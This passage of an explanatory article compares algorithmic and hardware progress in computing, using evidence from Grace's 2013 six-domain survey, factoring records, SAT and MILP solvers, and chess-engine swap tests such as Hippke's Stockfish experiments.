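# Algorithmic progress compared with hardware progress in AI: the evidence

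## How can progress be divided between algorithms and hardware?

Computers improve at a task because engineers build faster and cheaper machines and because researchers find better algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs carry out. Several researchers have tried to measure how much each contributed to progress in chess, Go, logic problems, industrial planning, image recognition and language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gathered much of the early evidence. The answers differ a good deal, partly because the fields differ and partly because researchers have used the same words to ask different questions.

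Hardware progress means better machines that do more computation per second or per dollar. Algorithmic progress means getting better performance from the same amount of computation, or the same performance from less. Researchers call the amount of computation used *compute* and often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

### Better machines, bigger budgets, better algorithms

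A laboratory can also get more compute by spending more money, without any technical progress. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates the effects of spending, hardware and algorithms using two functions. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h is the price performance of the hardware. Those operations produce performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithm. Better chips change f_h, better algorithms change f_a, and a bigger budget changes only i.

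Prices alone cannot show how much progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper computation and better algorithms both contributed to that drop.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The periods do not match exactly, but 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the growth in compute. On these figures, most of that growth comes from higher spending, so a study that compares algorithms with "compute" in this period is comparing them largely with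 spending.

Researchers can look up chip prices and estimate budgets, but they have no comparable index for the quality of algorithms. They usually work out how much progress compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this as C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, T is training compute, and A, the algorithms, is whatever remains when C is divided by T. Economists estimate productivity in the same way, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Both methods have the same weakness, because the remainder includes everything the measured inputs miss. For language models, that includes better training data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

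Some advances also fall on the boundary between algorithms and hardware. As Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, FlashAttention, a way of organising one part of a language model's calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. Measurements of running time therefore capture the full speedup, while FLOP counts miss it entirely.

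### Training compute and running compute

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, uses compute at two stages. Training compute is used to produce the network by adjusting its internal numbers over many examples. Running compute, also called inference compute, is used each time the finished network runs. Traditional chess programs and logic solvers use nearly all their compute while they run, so studies of them measure running compute. Studies of image classifiers and language models mostly measure training compute.

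Developers can often trade training compute for running compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much each network searched ahead during play. On the largest board, a tenfold increase in training compute could reduce the running compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen, down to the point where the network barely searched. A study that tracked only running compute would count this reduction as algorithmic progress, even though the developer had only shifted compute from running to training.

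Training compute can be counted with or without the experiments that precede the final training run. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, count only the final run. Their total therefore excludes automated searches for better network designs, which can use a lot of compute. It also misses the compute saved by some algorithms that make training more reliable and so help researchers avoid many failed attempts.

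Even operations per second is an imperfect measure of how much a machine can do when running trained models. Epoch AI (2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the compute capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

### Fixed performance or fixed compute

Researchers can measure an algorithmic gain by fixing the performance and asking how much compute it takes to reach it, or by fixing the compute and asking how good the performance is. Pilz and colleagues call the corresponding changes over time the access effect (more people can afford a given result) and the performance effect (a given budget buys a better result). On a graph with compute along the bottom and performance up the side, a better algorithm shifts the whole curve, and the two methods measure that shift horizontally and vertically.

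When researchers hold performance fixed, they measure progress as a speedup, the factor by which the time or compute needed for a task has fallen. Speedups are easy to compare across fields, and researchers often restate them as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to halve. But the measured speedup depends on which level of performance the researcher fixes. As Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, early systems can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, those systems might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, and algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

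Measuring performance gains at fixed compute avoids choosing a target, but the gains are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown give the example of a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99%, which is far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold and the second cuts them by slightly less than half.

The two methods give the same result only when the gain is the same size at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats capability as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute, with slope k and height b. If a new algorithm raises b, it saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If it raises k, the saving grows with the compute used, so the improvement is scale-dependent. Improvements to ordinary algorithms can also be scale-dependent. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson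 (2021) consider an improvement that cuts the work for a problem of size n from n steps to log₂ n steps. For n = 4, the work falls from 4 steps to 2, a twofold gain. For n = 16, it falls from 16 steps to 4, a fourfold gain.

Scale-dependent improvements make even the annual rate of progress hard to state. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger language models that all use one modern design. Compared with an older kind of network, the LSTM, these models become about 63% more efficient each year. Compared with a plain version of the transformer, the design on which current language models build, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Because the modern design doesn't change, the apparent progress over the LSTM comes entirely from growing compute, which increases an advantage the design had from the start. Using the formula C = A × T would wrongly attribute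 this progress to A.

### Elo ratings

Studies of chess and Go usually fix the conditions of play and measure performance in Elo points, a rating scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. The difference D between two ratings predicts the score of the higher-rated player, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the world chess federation, gives this close approximation to the official tables:

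expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger player should score 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating in a pool of players would not change them. Comparing ratings from different pools is therefore of little use.

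Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor often adds a roughly fixed number of points. Jones found that in Hex, ten times more training compute added about 500 points over the range where strength was still rising steadily. At that rate, a new algorithm that added 500 points with no extra compute would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The rate differs between games, so a researcher has to measure it before converting points into speedups. When the rate is roughly constant, the points gained from hardware and from programs add up, and dividing either by the total gives its share.

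### Shares of a multiplied gain

Speedups multiply, so if credit is divided by counting the seconds each improvement saves, the split depends on which came first. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds. A new machine is 10 times faster and a new program needs a tenth of the work, so together they cut the time to 1 second, a 100-fold speedup. If the machine arrives first, it cuts the time from 100 seconds to 10, saving 90, and the program then saves only 9. If the program arrives first, it saves the 90 seconds and the machine saves 9. Whichever arrives first gets 91% of the credit, even though the two improvements are equally good.

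Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

share of gains = log(speedup from one factor) / log(total speedup)

In the example, log 10 / log 100 = 1/2, so the machine and the program each get half, whichever came first. If the machine had been 20 times faster and the program 5 times better, the total would still be 100, and the program's share would be log 5 / log 100, or about 35%, whatever the base of the logarithm.

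Epoch AI uses this formula to divide the growth of training compute between faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Growth in the number of chips accounts for the largest share, about 40%.

The share credited to algorithms also depends on whether "hardware" means all growth in compute or only better chips. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithms became about 25 times more efficient. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective compute", the amount needed to get the same results with the algorithms of 2012. They called this estimate speculative because the 25-fold figure came from image classification alone. On their figures, algorithms contributed log 25 / log 7,500,000, or about 20%, of the rise. But most of the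 300,000-fold growth came from larger budgets and from running many chips at once. For better chips, Hernandez and Brown allow only the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser chips. They take this as a doubling of hardware efficiency about every two years, or 8-fold in six years. If hardware counts only that 8-fold gain, the algorithms' share is about 61%.

### Swap tests

So far the examples have assumed that a new program brings the same speedup on every machine. A swap test checks this by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. With the two ordinary pairings, that makes four measurements. The times in this table are invented:

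| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| **New program** | 100 seconds | 1 second |

The old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine, and the new program takes 1 second on the new machine, a 1,000-fold speedup. Both mixed pairings take 100 seconds. Although that tie suggests an even split, algorithms' share of the gains depends on which machine is used to compare the programs, and neither choice is wrong. On the old machine, the new program is 10 times faster than the old one, so algorithms account for one third of the gains (log 10 / log 1,000). On the new machine, it is 100 times faster, so they account for two thirds (log 100 / log 1,000).

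The gap arises because the new program and the new machine suit each other. For example, the program might need more memory than the old machine has. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) warn in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* that hardware and algorithms cannot be fully separated, since programmers write for the features of new chips and chip designers adapt their designs to new programs.

One solution is to average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be switched from old to new. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for algorithms, compute and data, which can be switched in six orders. The average is called the Shapley value. In the table above, it gives algorithms half the credit. This is a fair way to divide a joint gain, but it is a convention, and it cannot show what would have happened if hardware had not improved.

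Real swap tests, such as those in chess and in SAT solving (deciding whether a logical formula can be made true), also have practical limits. The tasks have to be easy enough for the old pairing to finish but still be difficult for the new one. Testers usually set a time limit, which was 900 seconds per problem in the test by Fichte and colleagues. A run that would have taken sixteen minutes then counts the same as one that would have taken a week. If the testers report only how many problems each pairing solved, readers can see which side won but cannot calculate the shares, because the formula needs speedups.

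### Why forecasters separate the two

People often forecast AI by extending trends, which can end for different reasons. Improvements in chips depend on advances in manufacturing. Spending depends on investors, and costs that rise 3.5-fold a year grow more than 500-fold in five years. Algorithmic progress depends on people finding new ideas, and for some problems there may be none left to find. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of the algorithms they studied stopped improving because they had already reached the mathematical optimum.

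The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can shift a forecast by years. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much compute a human-level system would need and when someone could afford it. Its original median date was around 2050. Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

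Gundlach and colleagues doubt that algorithmic progress is independent enough of hardware to make up for a shortage of chips. If the largest algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, then limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation would slow algorithmic progress too, and researchers with little compute would struggle to tell which new ideas were good. Their experiments used small models, so the claim about large ones rests on extrapolation. Still, forecasters extrapolate from years in which the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold annually, and those years offer little direct evidence of how fast algorithms would improve without that growth.

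## What did the first survey of six fields find?

Katja Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI wanted the data for a debate about an "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on at increasing speed. Earlier in 2013, MIRI had published Eliezer Yudkowsky's report on Good's thesis, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. MIRI presented Grace's survey as evidence on the same question when it announced the survey that August in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*.

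Grace reasons that once the most capable minds are software, they can improve as quickly as their algorithms do. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Large jumps would also matter, because one lucky insight could put a small group far ahead of its rivals. She doesn't treat past rates as a direct forecast, since human-level AI would probably attract more investment and would itself be a more productive researcher. Her report opens with questions about the speed and shape of progress, though people now mostly cite it for the division between algorithms and hardware, which those questions don't cover.

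### Method and headline

Grace calls the report a collection of first glances. She gathered competition results, rating lists, tables of records, charts from other people's talks and specialists' impressions. She ran no swap tests, but recommends running historical algorithms on modern machines as a next step. Where a source combined hardware and software progress, she roughly estimated hardware's contribution and attributed the rest to software. She had little data on research effort and assumed it stays roughly stable over a few years.

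Her headline is that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. She doesn't define "as large as", but logarithms are the natural reading, since much of her evidence consists of Elo ratings and charts of exponential growth. If algorithmic gains are r times as large as hardware gains on that scale, then:

algorithms' share of gains = r / (1 + r)

The share of progress due to algorithms is one third if r = 0.5 and one half if r = 1. While machines became 1,000 times faster, better algorithms would have sped up programs by a further 32 to 1,000 times.

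### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Nobody knows an efficient general way to factor very large numbers on ordinary computers. The RSA encryption system depends on that difficulty, so researchers have kept careful records. Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or about 5.5 digits a year.

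Four years later, AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, a revision of Grace's work by a project that studies the future of AI, gave an average of about 4.5 digits a year. Most of the difference comes from the end date. Going from 20 digits in 1970 to 232 in 2009 is an average of 5.4 digits a year, but nobody set a record in the next eight years, and counting those years lowers the average to 4.5. *Integer Factoring Records* lists records of 240 digits in December 2019 and 250 in February 2020. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reports that a 260-digit number was factored on 3 September, and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, describes factoring a 270-digit number on 19 September with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Since 2009 the record has grown by about 2.3 digits a year.

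Each factoring record tended to use more compute than the last, so the growth in digits doesn't by itself show what algorithms contributed. Grace estimates that the processor time behind the records, adjusted for processor speed, grew about 10,000-fold after 1990. Her sources changed their unit of measurement in 2000, so the figure is approximate. AI Impacts notes that the computation a dollar could buy grew by a similar amount, perhaps 100,000-fold between 1990 and 2010. The records therefore show roughly what people could factor for a fixed sum. Bigger budgets probably explain little of the progress, but the records don't separate the effect of better chips from that of better algorithms.

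Separating them requires knowing how quickly the work grows with the number of digits, which AI Impacts left for further research. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, give a formula that allows a rough attempt. The number field sieve, the method behind modern records, needs work that grows approximately as

exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

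where N is the number to factor. The record stood at 116 digits in 1990 and 232 in 2009, and on this formula the larger number takes about 1.4 million times as much work. Compute grew only about 10,000-fold. That leaves a factor of about 140 for algorithms, or 35% of the gains, near the bottom of Grace's range. But Boudot and colleagues warn that the formula is inaccurate, and a tenfold error in either direction would put the share anywhere from 22% to 44%. Grace's own verdict, that the split is unclear, still seems right.

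Boudot and colleagues also provide a cleaner comparison for the discrete logarithm, a related problem that a version of the same sieve can solve. In 2019 they set a record with a 795-bit number, up from 768 bits in 2016. On similar hardware, the most computationally demanding stage took 25% less time than in 2016. By the formula, the larger problem should have needed more than twice the work, so their methods were about three times as efficient. That is close to the pace of hardware that doubles in speed every two years. The gain came from careful choice of settings and ideas that specialists had known for some time, without any fundamentally new algorithm.

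The 2026 records are harder to classify because they combine hardware and software gains. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA, attributes them to engineers moving the existing sieve onto graphics processors. Algorithms are also improving. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers.

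### Physics simulations

For physics, Grace relied on a 2004 report that David Keyes and colleagues prepared for the US Department of Energy's Office of Science. One of its charts tracks simulations of magnetic fusion, in which magnetic fields confine a hot gas. The effective speed of the simulations grew exponentially, and hardware and other improvements contributed about equally. Grace's summary that physics progress was "roughly half due to hardware" rests mainly on this chart, which comes with little explanation. She also notes that the report seems to have been written to win support for such simulations, so Keyes and colleagues probably chose examples that showed fast progress.

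The same report contains a second case that doesn't fit the summary. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers alone would have sped up simulations of spin systems, which are simple models of magnetic materials, about 1,000-fold. New theory and algorithms added another factor of ten million, which is 70% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Grace calls this evidence anecdotal.

### Speech, parsing and translation

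Grace's machine-learning data cover vision and three language tasks. Researchers measured accuracy in all three language tasks and saw early gains followed by slow improvement.

Roger K. Moore, who had studied progress in speech recognition, thought that error rates for transcribing conversation were approaching a floor, with 20 to 50% of words still wrong. On broadcast news, each time the training data was multiplied by the same factor, the error rate fell by roughly the same number of percentage points. Moore extrapolated that a program would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech to make no errors.

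Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Grace lists reported accuracies of 60 to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. The gain of 3.2 percentage points after 1992 cut errors by about a third. The figures come from different tests, and some critics thought researchers had tuned their programs to a few standard collections of text.

For translation, Grace compared groups that entered official US evaluations in both 2008 and 2009, and most scored better the second time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis said that in language processing, a trivial method often does fairly well, moderate effort improves on it, and after that even huge amounts of data and tuning bring little. He recalled a translation system that scored 0.37 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, while its competitors scored 0.35. A colleague told him that even those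 two points were very hard to gain.

The slow climb doesn't prove that progress slowed, because gains in percentage points are hard to compare. The larger problem is that none of these records separates the contributions of algorithms, hardware and growth in training data, so they can't support or contradict the headline.

### Does the headline follow from the data?

Grace shows no calculation that derives the range of 50 to 100% from her data. In her conclusion she lists annual rates for several fields and says they suggest roughly equal contributions from algorithms and hardware. One way to check this is to compare her rates with hardware that doubles in speed every two years, or improves 1.41-fold a year.

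For SAT solvers, the report's summary gives an improvement of 5 to 15% a year. If solving times fall by 5% a year, the algorithmic gain is about 15% of the hardware gain on a log scale (ln(1/0.95) / ln(1.41)). If they fall by 15%, it is about 47%. Grace's tables of SAT competition results show faster progress than her summary, with solving times falling by an average of 12 to 29% a year depending on the type of problem. For mixed-integer programming (MILP), she reports that algorithms doubled in speed every year, which is twice the hardware gain on the same log scale. The table lists these results alongside her estimates for games and physics.

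| Evidence | Algorithmic gain relative to hardware | Algorithms' share of gains |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, rates in the summary | 15–47% | 13–32% |
| SAT, rates in the competition tables | 37–99% | 27–50% |
| Chess and Go | about 100% | about half |
| Fusion simulations | about 100% | about half |
| MILP | 200% | 67% |
| Spin models | 233% | 70% |

The headline finding fits the middle of this table reasonably well, but the figures range from 13% to 70%. It also covers fewer fields than the report's title suggests, because the report gives no split between hardware and algorithms for factoring or the language tasks. For chess, Grace says only that very noisy estimates are consistent with an even split.

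The comparison also depends on the assumed pace of hardware progress. In its work on factoring, AI Impacts estimates that computation per dollar grew about tenfold every four years, which means it doubled about every 14 months. Against that faster pace, the MILP gain falls from 200% of the hardware gain to 120%, and the SAT rates in the summary fall to between 9% and 28%. Grace's range has to be read against a particular hardware rate, and she doesn't settle on one.

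### Which evidence deserves more weight?

Grace warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly. She therefore prefers assessments planned before the results were known, such as competitions, to retrospective accounts, and problems that researchers singled out early to those they chose after seeing progress. The two largest gains in the table come from cases that drew attention because of their speedups, while the SAT figures come from competitions. By her standard, the lower half of the table deserves less weight, and a share of between a quarter and a half is easier to defend than two thirds.

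Her other main caution, which also applies to competitions, is that tasks that are easy to measure probably improve faster than the qualities people care about, particularly when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, it is easier to score a speech recogniser under set conditions than to find out how many everyday situations it works in. She concludes that measured progress will tend to overstate the progress that matters. But measurements of speed can also understate progress, because programmers sometimes give up speed to make software more general, usable and easy to maintain.

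In the online discussion of Grace's report, one participant guessed that the fields were largely those with the most accessible data, so that the work could "start under the streetlight".

AI Impacts repeated the finding along with some of these doubts. Its *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) restates the range of 50 to 100% but attaches "low confidence" to it. AI Impacts says that it had not recently examined the topic with care, that the summary took no account of developments since 2013, and that progress in machine learning in particular seemed to have sped up. The page consists mainly of excerpts and charts from the 2013 report, so anyone who cites both sources is citing the same evidence twice.

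## How much of the progress in chess came from better programs?

Chess has an unusually long record, and many of the old programs still run, so researchers can do the kind of swap tests that Grace recommended. Their estimates of the share of progress due to better programs range from about a third to more than two thirds. Much of the disagreement arises because extra compute adds far more strength to a weak player than to a strong one.

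### How an engine turns compute into strength

A chess program, or engine, searches through possible lines of play and evaluates the positions at the end of them. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the traditional kind of evaluation as a sum. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350 hundredths of a pawn and a rook for about 500, with adjustments for such things as an exposed king. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player always picks their best move. A deeper search finds consequences that the evaluation misses, such as the loss of a piece three moves later. Programmers count depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player.

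A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so without shortcuts each extra ply of depth multiplies the number of positions to search by about 35. Pruning reduces this multiplier. The classic method, alpha-beta search, drops a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move the engine has already found. This doesn't change the engine's choice, and in the best case it cuts the multiplier to its square root, about 6. Two later methods risk missing a good move. Late move reductions search the less promising moves to a smaller depth. Null-move pruning lets the losing side move twice in a row, and abandons the line if that side is still losing. Regan credits these two methods with much of the gain from software, and says that reducing the depth of unpromising moves can bring the multiplier below 2.

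If each ply multiplies the work by b, a search of N positions reaches a depth of about

depth = log N / log b

For a million positions, that is about 4 plies without pruning (b = 35), 8 with alpha-beta (b = 6) and 20 when b = 2. Each ply is worth less when b = 2, because the engine skips most of the moves. The formula also shows that better pruning is a scale-dependent improvement, which adds more depth on faster hardware. A machine that is 1,000 times faster adds about 4 plies when b = 6 but 10 when b = 2.

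### Belle and the rating lists

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the chess machine Belle, made the first careful measurements of how search depth affects playing strength in the 1970s. He set up matches between versions of Belle that differed only in search depth. Grace reports that each extra level added about 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Above 2,000, and beyond about seven levels, the gain per level shrank. David Levy and Monty Newborn, who wrote about these tests in 1991, estimated that searching one more level requires a sixfold increase in speed. On that estimate, 200 points per level is about 77 points for each doubling of speed.

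Levy and Newborn also argued that stronger programs still gained 200 points per level. Between 1978 and 1989, the best ratings had risen by 200 points for every level that faster hardware added. Grace points out that this would mean software had barely improved in eleven years, which she finds implausible.

The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose fairly smoothly by about 50 Elo a year between 1985 and 2007. This rise reflects both better programs and faster hardware, because the testers occasionally moved to faster computers. To separate the two, Grace needed to know how many points faster hardware adds, but her sources disagree. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, so if speed doubles every two years, hardware contributes 30 of the 50 points a year. But when the Swedish testers changed their computers in 2008, ratings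 rose by only 120 points on average, although the new machines had twice the speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. After allowing for the cores and the operating system, Grace attributed 0 to 30 points to the doubling of speed, or at most 15 points a year. Her estimate that hardware provided about half of the progress lies between these two imprecise figures.

Matches on equal hardware at least confirm that programs improved. Rybka 4.1 is rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of early 2006, though most of the progress in those years came in a single jump in 2008. A participant in *Hardware vs Software*, a long argument on a forum for chess programmers, reported that Deep Fritz 11 had beaten Deep Fritz 8 by 31½ to 8½, which corresponds to a lead of about 230 Elo points.

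Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) attribute a much larger role to hardware in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. They also found that differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the other 12% to everything else, including algorithms. These percentages aren't shares of the gains, because computers and programs both improved steadily over those six decades, and comparing ratings with compute alone credits compute with software improvements made at the same time. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have shown by experiment that more compute makes engines stronger. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much of the historical gain came from compute.

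### Two early swap tests

In 2010 Bob Hyatt compared the current version of his engine, Crafty, with the one from 1995. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) summarises the result. On the same hardware, the new version was 360 points stronger. Hyatt's experiments suggested that Crafty gained about 80 points from each doubling of speed, so a 1,000-fold increase in speed, or about ten doublings, would add 800. Software's share of the total gain is then 360 / 1,160, or 31%. Hyatt doubted that Crafty had really gained 1,160 points, but he thought the ratio was about right. The calculation assumes that the tenth doubling adds as much as the first, and Thompson's results with Belle give reason to doubt that. If the later doublings added less, software's share would be larger.

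Four years later Albert Silver, a writer for the chess company ChessBase, heard two strong players claim that engines had improved only because computers had. He ran that year's Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two (Silver 2014, *Komodo 8*).

Silver's result implies that eight years of better software improved play at this level more than a 50-fold increase in speed would. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years becomes 16 times faster in eight years. Algorithms would then account for at least log 50 / log 800, or 58%, of the combined gain. But six games are a small sample, and Silver had to enter the moves by hand. One reader objected that a program from 2006 might not make efficient use of a processor from 2014. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the players' claim.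 It differs from Hyatt's result partly because Silver compared leading engines by different programmers, while Hyatt followed a single program.

### Slowing down a modern engine

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) first described a more systematic test by a researcher who writes online as Hippke. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the available algorithms are not good enough to do it. To look for one in chess, Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at world-champion level with a modern engine. He chose Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016 without a neural network.

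He repeated the work with fuller data in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He first needed a rating measured at a known amount of compute. Stockfish 8 was rated 3,302 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where it had an average of 22.5 seconds per move. At 777,000 positions a second, it could search about 17.5 million positions per move.

Hippke then played the engine against a copy of itself with half the time. Halving the time has the same effect as halving the speed of the machine, so he didn't need any old computers. He subtracted the measured loss from the rating, halved the time again and repeated the process until he had made twelve halvings. Each match had 100 games at first, and 1,000 in the second half of the series. The first halving cost 14 points and the last cost 335. The individual steps are noisy, but the pattern is clear when they are grouped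 in fours, so that each row of this table is a 16-fold cut in compute:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 97 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 899 |

Finally, he matched each amount of compute to a year, using published measurements of how fast Stockfish 8 runs on old processors. His first version had put Kasparov's level, about 2,850, within reach of a 486 home computer from 1994. The second moved the date to 1997, the year Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat Kasparov. Ordinary programs on home computers reached the same level only around 2006, so Stockfish 8 was about ten years ahead of them. Hippke's first version put the difference in compute at 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

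These dates are approximate. Hippke thinks his estimates of the compute available in a given year could be off by a factor of a few. The comparison with Kasparov is loose, because the engine's rating comes from games between engines and his from games between people. Hippke didn't limit Stockfish to the memory of a 1990s computer, which gave it an unfair advantage. But nobody had adapted it to such slow machines, and he guesses that this wasted another factor of a few in compute.

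The flattening at the top varies between engines. Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, still gained 70 points from a doubling of compute at about 4 million positions per move. For Stockfish 8, the gain had already fallen below that at around 1 million. Part of the flattening may come from the Elo scale itself, because strong engines draw so many games. Regan notes that if an engine can draw some fraction of its games against any opponent, no opponent can earn a much higher rating by playing it. If the engine drew one game in ten and lost the rest, a perfect player would score 95% against it and rank only about 510 points higher. An engine near this ceiling might find much better moves with more compute but gain few points.

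### Old programs on new machines

Hippke had tested new software on old hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked for the reverse, a test of old software on new hardware, and offered prizes of up to $10,000. The post divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Part of a new engine's lead may come from design choices that help only when it can search millions of positions.

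Christiano proposed two matches to measure this adaptation. The first tests how little compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on a computer from the old engine's time. The second tests how much compute the old engine needs to compete with the new engine running on a modern computer. In his hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1% of the old engine's compute in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's compute in the second. Software would then have improved 100-fold at the task the old engine was built for and 10,000-fold at the modern task, and the remaining factor of 100 would be adaptation. The first match could still understate what modern programmers can do, since few of them now work on engines for very slow computers.

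Hippke described his attempt at the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He and Christiano both wanted to use a 1990s version of Fritz, but it didn't work with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, from a series that had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. He ran it overnight against Stockfish on a modern machine, and it lost all 1,000 games. The gap was clearly huge, but it can't be calculated from this result because the Elo formula converts a score of zero into an infinite difference. Hippke estimated that collecting ten draws would take about 15 days of computing, and he was on holiday without a good computer. He could have slowed Stockfish down until the match was close, but that would have repeated his first experiment.

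He compared two closer versions instead, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. For hardware he chose a good desktop processor from each year, and the newer one ran Stockfish about 8 times faster. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13. Since 32 is five doublings and 8 is three, the shares are easy to work out:

algorithms' share = log 32 / (log 32 + log 8) = 5 / (5 + 3) = 62.5%

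Hippke himself used Elo points and credited algorithms with 50 to 70% of the progress. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with 8 times more compute. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so faster hardware closed 50% or 30% of it.

But both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they already measure the contribution of software alone. Total progress is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware, so software's share is 67% (379 / 568) with the smaller gap and 77% (631 / 820) with the larger.

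The larger gap is less believable. Engines that share most of their code tend to show bigger rating differences against each other than against other opponents, and Hippke concluded that the team's self-tests inflate the scores. His own measurements also cast doubt on the larger gap. The first three doublings gave Stockfish 3 an average of 63 points each. To close a gap of 631 points in five doublings, the last two would have to add 221 points each, although each further doubling normally adds less. The smaller gap requires only 95 points each, and the difference between 95 and 63 is within the noise of such tests. A share of 60 to 70% therefore fits this experiment better than either end of Hippke's range.

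All of Hippke's games in this experiment lasted 30 seconds or less. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces figures from Stockfish's testing system, where a program that runs 1% faster gains 2.10 points if each player has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, but 1.43 points if players have six times as long. Longer games would therefore probably reduce the number of points that Hippke's faster hardware added. They might also narrow the gap between the two versions, so it isn't clear whether the share of progress that came from better programs would rise or fall.

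Other differences between old and new set-ups seem less important. Hippke found that memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Complete tables of endgames with up to seven pieces, which now take up 140 terabytes, seem to add about 50 points.

### The champion of 1995

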